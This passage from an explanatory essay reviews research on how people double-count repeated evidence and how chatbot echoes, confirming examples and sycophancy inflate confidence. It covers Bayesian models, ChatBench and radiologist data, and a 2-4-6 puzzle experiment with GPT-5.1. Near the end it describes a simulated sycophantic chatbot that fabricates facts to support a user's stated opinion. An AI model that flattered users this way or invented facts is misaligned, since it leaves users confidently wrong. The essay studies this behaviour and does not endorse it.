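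Yousif and colleagues repeated the design with 240 new people each time. The table shows how much each kind of agreement raised ratings compared with reading one article on each side.

| Experiment | Four sources | One source, four reports |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, sources recalled before rating | 14 | 11 |
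| News articles, only people who had said that separate sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Yousif and colleagues used student essays to try to rule out a reasonable excuse for the error. Readers may assume that journalists check an expert's credentials before citing her, so four citations would be some evidence that she is good. Students are in no position to check. But as Yousif and colleagues acknowledge, readers could still suppose that the students had all chosen the most persuasive source available. That shared choice would be weak evidence, like the follower's careful choice of a guru, and surely weaker than three more independent experts.

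Yousif and colleagues conclude that people are equally persuaded by the two kinds of agreement, which goes a little beyond their data. The gap in the first experiment was 2 points, but with 80 people in each group, the result is also compatible with a true gap of roughly 8 points, about half the benefit of having four experts. Separate sources had a small advantage in each of the first four experiments. That advantage became statistically significant when Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme ratings from the third experiment, and it did so again in a replication. People who have just recalled the sources may therefore discount the repetition a little, but much less than they should.

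Knowing the principle didn't remove the error either. In the fourth experiment, participants first said which would be more believable, articles with separate sources or articles that shared one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred a shared source. Among those who chose separate sources, the group shown a single expert cited four times still gained 14 points, while the group shown four experts gained 20. Each group had only about 40 people, too few to show whether the 6-point difference was real.

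### When people do discount a shared source

The result was very different when the articles reported that students had seen a bear at their school. Four witnesses raised belief by 23 points, but four reports of the same witness raised it by only 4. Repeating one witness still had a small effect after Yousif and colleagues removed extreme ratings, so participants may not have fully discounted the repetition.

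This experiment shows that people don't simply count articles. The difference probably arises because readers can easily see that a second report of a bear requires another person who saw it. It is harder to say what would make a second opinion on Japan's economy independent, because commentators may study the same figures but still use their own judgement. The driver's case has elements of both. A chatbot obviously hasn't heard her car, but she may think it has evaluated her diagnosis when it has only repeated it.

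*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* looked at more claims and at differences between people. Each of 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims after reading mock social-media posts. The posters either disagreed, agreed based on separate sources, or agreed based on shared ones. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus, and agreement was more persuasive when the claim was more likely to have a definite answer. Most people were swayed about equally whether the sources were separate or shared, but about 23% consistently gave more weight to agreement based on separate sources. This again suggests that a small average effect can hide people who treat repetition quite differently.

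Telling people how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions can also help. The psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai and her colleagues reduced the illusion of consensus this way, according to Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*. This fits Enke and Zimmermann's finding that people do better when they attend to the underlying signals.

People may also be wary when they have reason to suspect that a speaker is copying others. Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence on this as mixed for cases where speakers hear earlier opinions before giving their own. They suggest that people can use their knowledge of social pressure, such as the wish to fit in, to recognize agreement that carries little information. A chatbot user would need to be similarly suspicious of a machine that has no obvious social reason to agree with her.

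### Belief from familiarity

Repetition can also make a claim more believable even when people don't miscount the sources behind it. People judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported the effect in 1977. They asked students to rate plausible statements in several sessions, and ratings rose for the statements that were repeated. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

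Familiarity can lead to the same error in a different way. Double-counting involves reasoning badly about evidence, whereas a person affected by familiarity may not think about evidence at all, or remember where she heard the statement. Familiarity may also affect how widespread an opinion seems. Yousif and colleagues cite research by Weaver, Garcia, Schwarz and Miller (2007) on people who judge an opinion's popularity by how familiar it feels, so one person who keeps repeating it can make it seem widely held.

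Familiarity does not explain Enke and Zimmermann's main result well. Their intermediaries mostly reported new numbers, such as 10.5 and 11, rather than repeating A's 12. Participants could only give A's signal too much weight by combining these numbers wrongly. Familiarity also doesn't easily explain why a hint to think about the intermediaries would help.

People who read four favourable articles in Yousif and colleagues' experiments met the claim more often than those who read one, so familiarity could explain part of the effect. That part seems to have been small in a single sitting, because belief barely rose when participants in the bear experiment read four articles repeating a single witness's claim. Familiarity could have a larger effect when people meet a claim again days or weeks later.

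The difference affects how the error can be corrected. If the driver has counted a chatbot's paragraph about wheel bearings as a second opinion, she can lower her confidence once she realizes that it came from her own message. But if the diagnosis seems right because she has now read it five times, she has no second opinion to discount, and knowing where the words came from may not make them feel less true. Warnings about repetition therefore have to be tested separately for each kind of error.

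## What happens when an AI adviser relies on the evidence the user already has?

People who count repeated evidence twice may still gain from an AI's reply if it also contains enough evidence they haven't seen. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model an AI adviser that has some of the same evidence as the user. They work out when its advice helps the user and when it makes the user less accurate.

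### A shared pool of cues

The model treats everything that bears on a question as a pool of cues. If the driver is estimating the cost of replacing the bearing, the cues include the price of the part, the local hourly rate and what her neighbour paid. She and the AI each have some of these cues and average the ones they have. In the model, the cues are equally informative and their errors are independent, so an average of more cues is more precise.

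Let τ_H be the precision of the driver's average and τ_A the precision of the AI's. She also had a rough expectation before she looked at any cues, with precision τ_0. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has:

λ = AI's cues that the user already has ÷ all the AI's cues

The driver knows how precise each source is. Her only mistake is correlation neglect, so she adds the precisions as if the two averages were independent. This gives T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A. She weights each source by its share of T and expects a squared error of 1/T. Her expected squared error is really

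1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The term 1/T is the error she would have if all the AI's evidence were new to her. The term 2λτ_A/T² is the error added by overlap, which arises because the AI tells her less than she thinks and because she gives the shared cues too much weight. With no overlap, her assumption of independence is correct and this term is zero.

The table applies the formula to a case where all three precisions are 1. Without the AI, the driver's expected squared error is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H), or 0.50. The last column is for a user who knows the overlap and uses only the new part of the AI's evidence.

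| Overlap (λ) | Error she expects | Her actual error | Error of a user who allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

A user who allows for overlap never does worse with the AI than without it. Amin and colleagues prove that the benefit of advice equals the value of the new information minus a penalty for misusing it. At an overlap of 0.75, the new information would cut the driver's error by about 0.03, but double-counting the shared evidence adds the same amount back.

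### Why half is the turning point for a weak AI

When the AI is weak, meaning it has only a few cues, its advice helps if the user already knows fewer than half of them and does harm if the user knows more than half. The cutoff is exactly one half because a repeated cue does as much harm as a new cue does good.

Let S be the driver's total precision without the AI, so that her squared error is 1/S. The AI now gives her one more cue, with a small precision c, and she adds c to her total. Dividing her weights by this larger total cuts her squared error by about 2c/S², before counting the effect of the added cue's own random error. If the cue is new, that random error adds about c/S², so her squared error falls by about c/S² overall. If she already had the cue, it now gets double weight. This quadruples its contribution to her squared error, which grows with the square of the weight. The increase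 is about 3c/S², so her squared error rises by about c/S² overall.

If the overlap is above one half, the AI has to be strong enough to make up for the double-counting. The condition is

τ_A > (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

An AI that has only the driver's cues can never meet this condition. At λ = 1, the AI would need more precision than her cues and prior expectation combined, but it can't have more cues than she does.

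A strong AI creates a different problem, because the driver might do better by copying its answer than by combining it with her own. Suppose the overlap is two-thirds and her prior expectation is as precise as her cues. Her combined estimate then beats both her own and the AI's only if the AI has between about 0.67 and 1.11 times her precision.

The cutoff at one half applies to accuracy, not confidence. At an overlap of 0.25, the AI cuts the driver's error from 0.50 to 0.39, but she thinks it has fallen to 0.33. Any overlap makes her overconfident, so evidence that an AI makes people more accurate doesn't show that their confidence is justified.

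### A pure echo

The bottom row of the table applies the model to a pure echo, a case that Amin and colleagues don't calculate. The AI has the same cues as the driver and returns the same estimate. Her actual error variance rises from 0.50 to 0.56, while she believes it has fallen to 0.33.

In the earlier example of an echoed price, the user's estimate stayed at $410 and only her certainty changed. Here the echo also makes her estimate worse, because she combines her cues with a prior expectation. Suppose she expected such repairs to cost about $350 and her cues now suggest $410. If the expectation and the cues are equally precise, her best estimate is $380. After one echo, she counts $410 twice and arrives at $390.

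### Does a better AI have less overlap?

Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between the AI's evidence and the user's depends mostly on the subject, not on how capable the AI is. If a stronger AI draws more cues at random from the same accessible pool, it picks up new and familiar ones in the same proportions. The overlap would change if the AI gained access to new kinds of information, such as data from another sensor.

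A conversation can also change the overlap between the user's evidence and the chatbot's, since the chatbot can use whatever the user types. Suppose a chatbot has ten cues about car repairs and a driver already knows two of them, an overlap of 20%. She then describes five other things she has noticed, and the chatbot uses all of them in its answer. It now has fifteen cues, seven of which she already knew, so the overlap is 47%. Including her observations may well improve the answer, but it also gives her more evidence to double-count.

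The model leaves out sycophancy. Its AI honestly reports the average of its cues and would give the same answer whatever the user hoped to hear, so users can become overconfident without any flattery.

### One flag or two

Amin and colleagues use a medical example to show how valuable independent agreement can be. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 patients, the doctor flags 70 of the 100 who are ill and 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so a patient flagged by the doctor alone has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the AI judges independently, it also flags 49 of those 70 ill patients and about 10 of the 999 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance.

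Amin and colleagues don't discuss what happens if the AI merely repeats the doctor's verdict. With the same numbers, all 1,069 patients the doctor flagged would then have two flags, but their chance of disease would still be 6.5%. A doctor who took the AI's flag as independent would put that chance at 83.1%.

Even a little copying removes most of the value of the second flag. Suppose the AI copies the doctor 10% of the time and otherwise judges independently. The AI alone is as accurate as before, but the chance of disease after two flags falls to only 32%. Two independent judges rarely both flag a healthy patient, so most of the shared false alarms come from copying.

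### Noticing the overlap and trusting the AI

A user who ignores overlap may still come to little harm if she gives the AI's advice little weight. In a follow-up by the same six researchers, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat these as separate traits. The question now has two possible answers, and the user measures evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so that independent pieces add up instead of multiplying. She chooses an answer according to whether this sum is positive or negative:

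w_H × her evidence + w_A × the AI's evidence

Awareness, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the true overlap between her evidence and the AI's that the user perceives. Trust multiplies the weight she gives the AI. At 1 she applies no discount, and below 1 she trusts the AI too little. With full awareness and a trust of 1, she gives two equally informed sources a weight of 1/(1 + λ) each. At complete overlap (λ = 1), each gets a weight of one half, so two identical reports count as one. With no awareness, she gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight equal to her trust, however much they overlap.

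Low trust slows confidence inflation but does not stop it. In the first section, one echo raised the driver's confidence that her bearing was worn from 75% to 90%, with no awareness and a trust of 1. If her trust is one quarter and she still has no awareness, the same echo raises her confidence only to 80%, and she needs four echoes to reach 90%.

Low trust also changes when a weak AI harms accuracy. For a user with no awareness, this happens if

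λ > 1 − trust/2

The cutoff is still 50% when trust is 1, but it rises to 87.5% when trust is 0.25. Kong and colleagues conclude that full trust isn't always the right target for people who double-count, though low trust also makes them underuse good advice.

### What workers did with AI advice

Kong and colleagues estimated both traits from ChatBench, a 2025 dataset by Chang, Anderson and Hofman. In that study, 643 crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues used the part in which workers answered alone, stated their confidence, read the AI's reply and answered again. They kept only cases where the AI recommended a definite answer, which left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

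The AI raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%. But workers with GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone (85% versus 88%), and workers with Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone.

Workers' estimated trust in the AI was 0.285, meaning they gave its evidence about a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational worker would. When their own answer differed from GPT-4o's, they switched to its answer 70% of the time. In a simulation, always choosing the answer more likely to be right meant switching 92% of the time and would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

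These workers would have done better to give GPT-4o's advice more weight. This conflicts with the simple explanation of overconfidence, in which people take an AI's word at face value.

But the figure of a quarter may exaggerate the workers' distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got a question right in up to 50 attempts. In about 62% of cases it was always right or always wrong, which they treated as near-certainty. Workers couldn't know this because they saw only one reply, so some of their caution was reasonable. The simulated rule also did 1.4 points worse than the real workers with Llama, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot weak answers.

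The estimate also provides little evidence about echoes. It depends mainly on how people respond to disagreement, because a worker whose first answer matches the AI's has little reason to change it. Someone might resist an AI that contradicts her and still feel much surer when it agrees. Kong and colleagues' analysis can't detect this because it includes workers' confidence only from before they saw the AI's reply.

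### How well did the workers notice overlap?

The ChatBench data don't establish how aware workers were that the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. One of Kong and colleagues' methods estimates awareness at 0.315 and the other at 1, the maximum. The main reason is that the overlap was small. By their preferred method, workers already had about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. At those levels, a fully aware worker should give the AI only about 5 to 7% less weight than one who ignores overlap completely, which is hard to detect in noisy answers. The other method puts overlap at 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, so the methods also differ on which AI's evidence overlapped more.

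Kong and colleagues do reject the idea that workers neglected overlap completely, because their model fits the data far worse when they set awareness to zero. But in the model, setting awareness to zero also makes workers give their own evidence full weight and weigh both AIs equally, so the poor fit could have other causes. Kong and colleagues also cite their estimates of overlap, which are reliably above zero, but these show only that there was some overlap to neglect, not that workers allowed for it.

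### When radiologists and an AI read the same X-ray

Neglect of overlapping evidence should be easier to detect where the overlap is large, as it is in an earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023. They asked 227 radiologists to judge the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. The AI saw the same X-rays but not the patients' clinical histories. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

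The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Their answers did move about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources:

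log odds with AI = 0.88 × own log odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

The best-fitting model treats the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's, and models that allow for the shared X-ray fitted much worse. So the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, close to the figure for ChatBench, and ignored its overlap with their own.

Low trust alone can't explain why uncertain predictions did harm. A radiologist who allows for overlap between her evidence and the AI's, but gives the AI too little weight, still adjusts her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough. If she ignores the overlap, she can adjust it in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI, using the same shadow, puts it at 30%. She should probably lower her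 estimate, because the AI's is lower than hers. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so if she treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, it counts in favour of an abnormality. With the estimated weights, her probability rises from 40% to about 50%.

The real radiologists showed the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the average probability they gave rose, although combining both sources correctly would have lowered it. This is more direct evidence about confidence than ChatBench's, because the radiologists stated probabilities both with and without the AI. It also shows that low trust in the AI doesn't prevent people from double-counting.

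Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister the comparison of models, and its results describe typical behaviour, which varied between radiologists. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. The AI's evidence overlapped with theirs only through the X-ray, because the AI was not shown their opinions, whereas a chatbot has usually been given the user's opinion before it replies.

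## What happens when a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own guess?

When a user tells a chatbot what she thinks, it may give her examples that would be typical if she were right. Batista and Griffiths modelled this kind of exchange and then tested the model's predictions on people.

### When the guess produces the data

In each round of the model, the user states a hypothesis with probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then generates a piece of data as if that hypothesis were true, and she applies Bayes' rule as if the data had come from the world.

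Suppose the driver wants to know what usually makes her model of car hum. She thinks either worn bearings cause 60% of hums and worn tyres 40%, or the reverse. She tells the chatbot which part she suspects, and it describes an owner whose hum had one of these causes. The chatbot describes a bearing case 60% of the time if she suspects bearings, and 40% of the time if she suspects tyres. Either way, she assumes the owner is a real person picked at random.

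She gives a bearing case a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of bearings. She starts at 50%, so one bearing case raises her belief in bearings to 60%, and one tyre case lowers it to 40%. If it rises to 60%, another bearing case would take it to 69.2%, and a tyre case would take it back to 50%.

At 60%, she suggests bearings with probability 0.6 and tyres with probability 0.4, so the chance of a bearing case is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the chance of a tyre case is 0.48. Her average belief after the round is therefore 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%, the same as before the round.

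This is true for any number of hypotheses and any likelihoods. Let p(h) be the user's belief in hypothesis h, and p(d | h) the probability of data d if h is true. Because the chatbot generates data from whatever hypothesis she states, the chance that she sees d is

p(d) = sum over all h of p(h) × p(d | h)

Bayes' rule gives her new belief in h as p(h) × p(d | h) ÷ p(d). To average this over everything the chatbot might show her, we multiply it by p(d) and add up the results:

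average new belief in h = sum over all d of p(d) × [p(h) × p(d | h) ÷ p(d)] = p(h)

The two p(d) terms cancel because the chatbot shows her each piece of data exactly as often as she expects to see it, and the probabilities p(d | h) add up to 1. So her average belief stays at 60%, and the chatbot's data don't move users towards the truth on average. Real data would not match her expectations in this way. If bearings really were the usual cause and she heard about real owners, her average belief would rise to 61.5% in one round and approach 100% over many.

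### Why each user still becomes more certain

An unchanged average can hide large changes in individual beliefs. After one round, half of the users who started at 50% are at 60% and half are at 40%, so each of them now favours one of the two hypotheses with 60% confidence. Later rounds spread them further apart. The average stays at 50% because the users who become sure of bearings balance those who become sure of tyres.

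Over a whole conversation, the examples have the same probabilities as if a coin toss had picked one of the two hypotheses at the start and every example had come from that one. The user gradually learns which hypothesis was picked, but mistakenly believes they are learning about cars. The table shows the average confidence of users who start at 50%, and how often the hypothesis they favour is true, assuming that bearings and tyres are equally likely to be the usual cause.

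| Examples seen | Average confidence in the favoured hypothesis | How often it is true, with the chatbot's examples | How often it is true, with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| 9 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 49 | 92% | 50% | 92% |
| 99 | 98% | 50% | 98% |

With real examples, confidence and accuracy rise together, and the user stays calibrated. With the chatbot's examples, only confidence rises.

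A user who starts with good evidence can lose accuracy. Suppose the driver has sound reasons for being 75% confident that bearings are the usual cause. Without the chatbot, she would pick bearings and be right 75% of the time. After a very long conversation, she has a 75% chance of being almost certain of bearings and a 25% chance of being almost certain of tyres, whichever is true. She is then right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

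The averages also mask a shift towards whatever the user has just suggested. When a driver who is 60% confident that bearings are the cause suggests bearings, her confidence in them rises on average to 61.5%, as it would if she were hearing about real owners and bearings were the usual cause. When she suggests tyres, her confidence in tyres rises on average from 40% to 42.3%. The rise is bigger for tyres, but she suggests bearings more often, so the two effects cancel.

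The rises and falls in her belief stop cancelling out if she always suggests the hypothesis she thinks more likely, which seems closer to how people talk to chatbots. Her average belief in bearings then drifts upwards from 60%, even if tyres are the real culprit. The average therefore stays unchanged only under a particular assumption about how users choose what to say, but she makes no progress towards the truth either way.

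The chatbot in this model sometimes gives examples that count against the user's suggestion, and it doesn't choose its examples to please her. The sycophantic chatbot of Chandra and colleagues instead picks whichever reply most raises her belief in what she has just said.

### Why nothing alerts the user

People often discover mistakes when events surprise them. Suppose the driver is 90% confident that bearings are to blame, when the usual cause is actually tyres. She would expect 58% of owners to report a bearing problem, but only 40% of real owners would. If she kept count, she would eventually notice more tyre cases than she expected and begin to doubt her view.

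She would not get this warning from the chatbot's examples. At 90% confidence, she suggests bearings nine times in ten, so the chatbot describes a bearing case 58% of the time, as she expects. She sees the same mix of examples whether she is right or wrong, so even a careful statistician couldn't detect the problem from the examples alone. The statistician would need to know how the chatbot produced them or compare them with information from another source.

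### The 2-4-6 puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a modified version of the 2-4-6 puzzle from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and after each set he told them truthfully whether it obeyed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident they had found it.

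Wason's rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one. Most of the others proposed a narrower rule, such as "increasing in intervals of two", after testing sets that fitted it. Students whose first announcement was right had tried eight sets on average, while those whose first was wrong had tried fewer than four. The successful students had also tested more sets that contradicted their current idea than sets that fitted it, while the unsuccessful ones had tested about four fitting sets for every one that didn't fit.

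Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, offered a more charitable explanation of the students' habit than a preference for flattering evidence. They called it a positive test strategy, which means examining cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes". Such a test can refute the hypothesis if the answer turns out to be "no", but whether that can happen depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule.

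If the guess is "up by two" and the rule is "increasing", every set that fits the guess also fits the rule. Positive tests therefore always get a "yes", and the student has to try something like 2-4-7 to discover her mistake. Wason chose his rule to create this problem. If the guess is broader than the rule, only positive tests can expose the error. Klayman and Ha argued that positive testing is a good rule of thumb in many realistic conditions, but that it misleads people when it doesn't suit the task.

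They also discussed the rule that Batista and Griffiths later used, "three even numbers". This rule overlaps with the guess "up by two", but each allows sets that the other excludes, such as 4-6-2 for the rule and 1-3-5 for the guess. A player who made up her own positive tests could therefore try 1-3-5, hear "no", and learn that her guess was wrong.

If a chatbot offers only sequences like 8-10-12, which fit both the rule and her guess, she loses that opportunity because she never sees 1-3-5 or 4-6-2.

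### What the players did

In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, 557 people played three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Players guessed the rule, received sequences of numbers and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The five groups differed in how the sequences were chosen. One group played with the unmodified chatbot. For three other groups, the chatbot was instructed to confirm the player's guess, to disconfirm it, or to be agreeable. The fifth group saw random sequences of even numbers, which fit the rule but were chosen without regard to the guess.

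| Sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Unmodified chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The agreeable chatbot falls between the confirming and disconfirming ones on discovery, with 11.8% of its players finding the rule.

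Players who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified chatbot. The random sequences came from the rule rather than from the player's guess, so they usually contradicted guesses like "up by two". The kind of sequence also accounted for about 36% of the variation in confidence ratings between players.

The confirming and disconfirming chatbots' effects on confidence differed by about 30 points. More players found the rule with the disconfirming chatbot, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Among players who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

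The difference in discovery between those two groups was not statistically significant. With roughly 111 players in each group, the results are compatible with disconfirming examples being anywhere from slightly worse than confirming ones to about 14 points better. So the experiment gives good evidence that disconfirming examples reduce confidence, but weak evidence that they help people find the right answer.

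Learning that a guess is wrong doesn't tell a person what is right. Wason saw the same difficulty in 1960. After he told students that their rule was wrong, slightly more than half of their next sets still fitted it, and three students announced the same rule again in different words. Random even sequences may work better because they vary in every respect except the one that matters, which makes that one easier to spot. Even so, about seven in ten players who saw them failed to find the rule, so poor examples weren't the only obstacle.

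### Could dropout explain the results?

In the random-sequence group, 16.1% of players gave no usable confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming-chatbot group. If frustrated players quit and successful ones stayed, random sequences would look more helpful than they were.

But dropout can't plausibly explain the main contrast. If the missing 16.1% of the random group had all failed to find the rule, and the published rate left them out, the rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, which is still four times the rate with the unmodified chatbot. If the missing participants' confidence had risen as much as the confirming group's, the random group's average would still have dropped by about 46 points.

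The small rise in confidence with the unmodified chatbot is less certain. It is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points, and that range doesn't account for missing players. Every group also saw examples, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's influence from any small gain in confidence players may have had simply from thinking about their guesses for three rounds.

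Batista and Griffiths emphasize that the unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as the one they told to confirm guesses. They used an equivalence test to check whether the differences between the two groups fell within limits they considered unimportant, and the groups passed on both confidence and discovery. But the limits were generous. For confidence, they allowed a difference of 11.3 points, about twice the unmodified chatbot's whole effect. For discovery, they allowed 11.9 points, although only 5.9% and 8.4% of players found the rule. The two chatbots clearly didn't differ enormously, but small effects are hard to distinguish with groups of this size, which is partly why Batista and Griffiths could call the chatbots' behaviour "indistinguishable".

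### How much of the confidence was unjustified?

A player who believed the chatbot was choosing at random from all the sequences that fit the rule should have become far more confident than real players did. With whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 125,000 sequences of three even numbers, counting every order and allowing repeats, but only 96 sequences that go up by two. A random draw is therefore about 1,300 times as likely to produce 8-10-12 under "up by two" as under "three even numbers". A player who started out evenly split between those rules should be 99.9% sure of "up by two", the wrong rule, after a single example.

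The observed rises were 5 to 10 points, and players had some room to go higher. A rating can't fall by more than its starting value, so players who saw random sequences must have started at an average of at least 57. If the other groups started at a similar level, we can't tell how close they were to the top of the scale, but nothing suggests that they became nearly certain. The experiment supports the direction of the effect the model predicts much better than the size of that effect.

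Perhaps players understood the sequences differently. A player might think that the chatbot had used her guess to choose a sequence, tested it, and found that it fit the rule. In that case, 8-10-12 still can't distinguish "up by two" from "three even numbers", but it can eliminate other rules.

Suppose a player gives 60% to "up by two", 20% to "three even numbers" and 20% to "numbers below ten". If she knows that 8-10-12 obeys the rule, she can reject "numbers below ten". Her belief in "up by two" should rise to 75%, and her belief in "three even numbers" to 25%. She has reasoned correctly, even though she is now more confident in a false rule. Some of the increase in the experiment may have been legitimate in this way rather than confidence inflation.

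The players' overall confidence is harder to justify. Fewer than 6% of those who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule, yet if they started about as confident as the random group, they rated their guesses above 60 on average by the end. Most of that overconfidence was already present in the first round. The chatbot added 5 points, which is small compared with both that initial overconfidence and the 57-point drop produced by random sequences.

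The published averages suggest that players were rating their confidence in their original guess. In the disconfirming group, confidence fell by 20.6 points overall and by 15.8 among players who never found the rule, which implies a drop of roughly 50 points among those who did. That makes sense if they were giving up their original guess, but not if they were rating their new, correct one. A steep fall in confidence in this experiment is therefore often a sign of learning. The larger harm from the chatbot's examples seems to be that they left people's mistakes uncorrected. Batista and Griffiths similarly describe the harm as the omission of evidence that would conflict with a narrow guess.

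### Was the chatbot trying to please?

The unmodified chatbot's examples tended to fit the player's guess, which makes them echoes under the definition used here. Sycophancy may have produced them, but Batista and Griffiths list other possible causes too. A model trained on human ratings may have learned to agree, but it may also treat a request for help as a request to check the guess, or simply continue the conversation in a way consistent with what the player wrote.

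Language models also favour positive tests when they play the game themselves. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models tried to discover hidden rules, and they were much more likely to fail in games where a larger share of their tests were positive. Wrong answers from the system that judged the tests made almost no difference. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) looks for ways to reduce the same weakness, which it measures as Wason did, by the ratio of tests that contradict a hypothesis to tests that fit it. It acknowledges that positive tests are not always a sign of bias, since they can expose a guess that is too broad.

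These models had no user's guess to agree with, so a habit of illustrating whatever hypothesis is under discussion could produce the same examples as a tendency to agree with users. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by presenting the guess as somebody else's, or as one the user doubts. The examples should then change if the chatbot is agreeing with the user, but not if it is only illustrating the hypothesis. The answer affects what developers should fix, because training a chatbot to flatter users less might not change its examples.

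Klayman and Ha describe an experiment in which Ryan Tweney and colleagues called sets of numbers that fit Wason's rule "DAX" and all other sets "MED". Players treated these as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on both. They succeeded much more often, even though they tried fewer sets that they expected to fail. The driver could similarly ask a chatbot for examples of humming tyres as well as humming bearings. But Tweney's players got honest answers from the experimenter. If the chatbot makes up both sets of examples to fit the request, comparing them may remind her of a possibility she had neglected, but she still won't learn which problem is more common.

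### From number sequences to ordinary conversations

Every reply in the experiment gave the player new numbers. Batista and Griffiths varied how those numbers were selected, so their results can't show whether players would also become more confident if a chatbot only restated their guess in better prose. Testing that would require one group whose chatbot reworded the guess without offering a sequence, and another group that received no reply.

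Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the puzzle was also abstract, short and unimportant to the players. They suggest that political and social beliefs may be harder to shift because people hold them more strongly to begin with. But developers may have trained chatbots to be especially careful not to offend people on those subjects, which could make the examples more one-sided.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment yet, and studies of more ordinary tasks don't show the same pattern. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), with 1,500 participants, found that a chatbot favoured considerations that supported people's initial leanings, yet talking to its ordinary version moved their choices away from those leanings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became more confident after discussing their opinions with an AI, but the increase did not differ significantly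 between an objective AI and a strongly sycophantic one. In such conversations, people can bring in facts of their own, ask for objections and hear reasons they had not considered. Players of the number puzzle depended on the sequences they were given, so the puzzle is a poor guide to how often selected examples mislead people elsewhere, though it tests their effect well.

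## Can an agreeable chatbot mislead a user who reasons perfectly?

Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that is more one-sided than the one in Batista and Griffiths's model. Their simulated user applies Bayes' rule without error, but she can still become almost certain of something false because she is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its replies.

### One round of conversation

The user wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations, the true answer is always that they are. Each round has four steps:

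1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with probability 0.7 and otherwise says that they are dangerous.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, such as the day's headlines about vaccines. Each fact supports the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5. The chatbot doesn't know which answer is true.
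3. The chatbot replies. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever would most raise the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, and it makes up a fact if it needs to. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

If the user changes her mind in the next round, the sycophantic chatbot supports the new opinion instead.

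Chandra and colleagues begin with a naive user, who assumes the chatbot is always impartial. She therefore gives every reply a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the answer it supports. She starts at 50%, so one reply suggesting vaccines are dangerous raises her belief in danger to 60%, and a later reply suggesting they are safe lowers it back to 50%.

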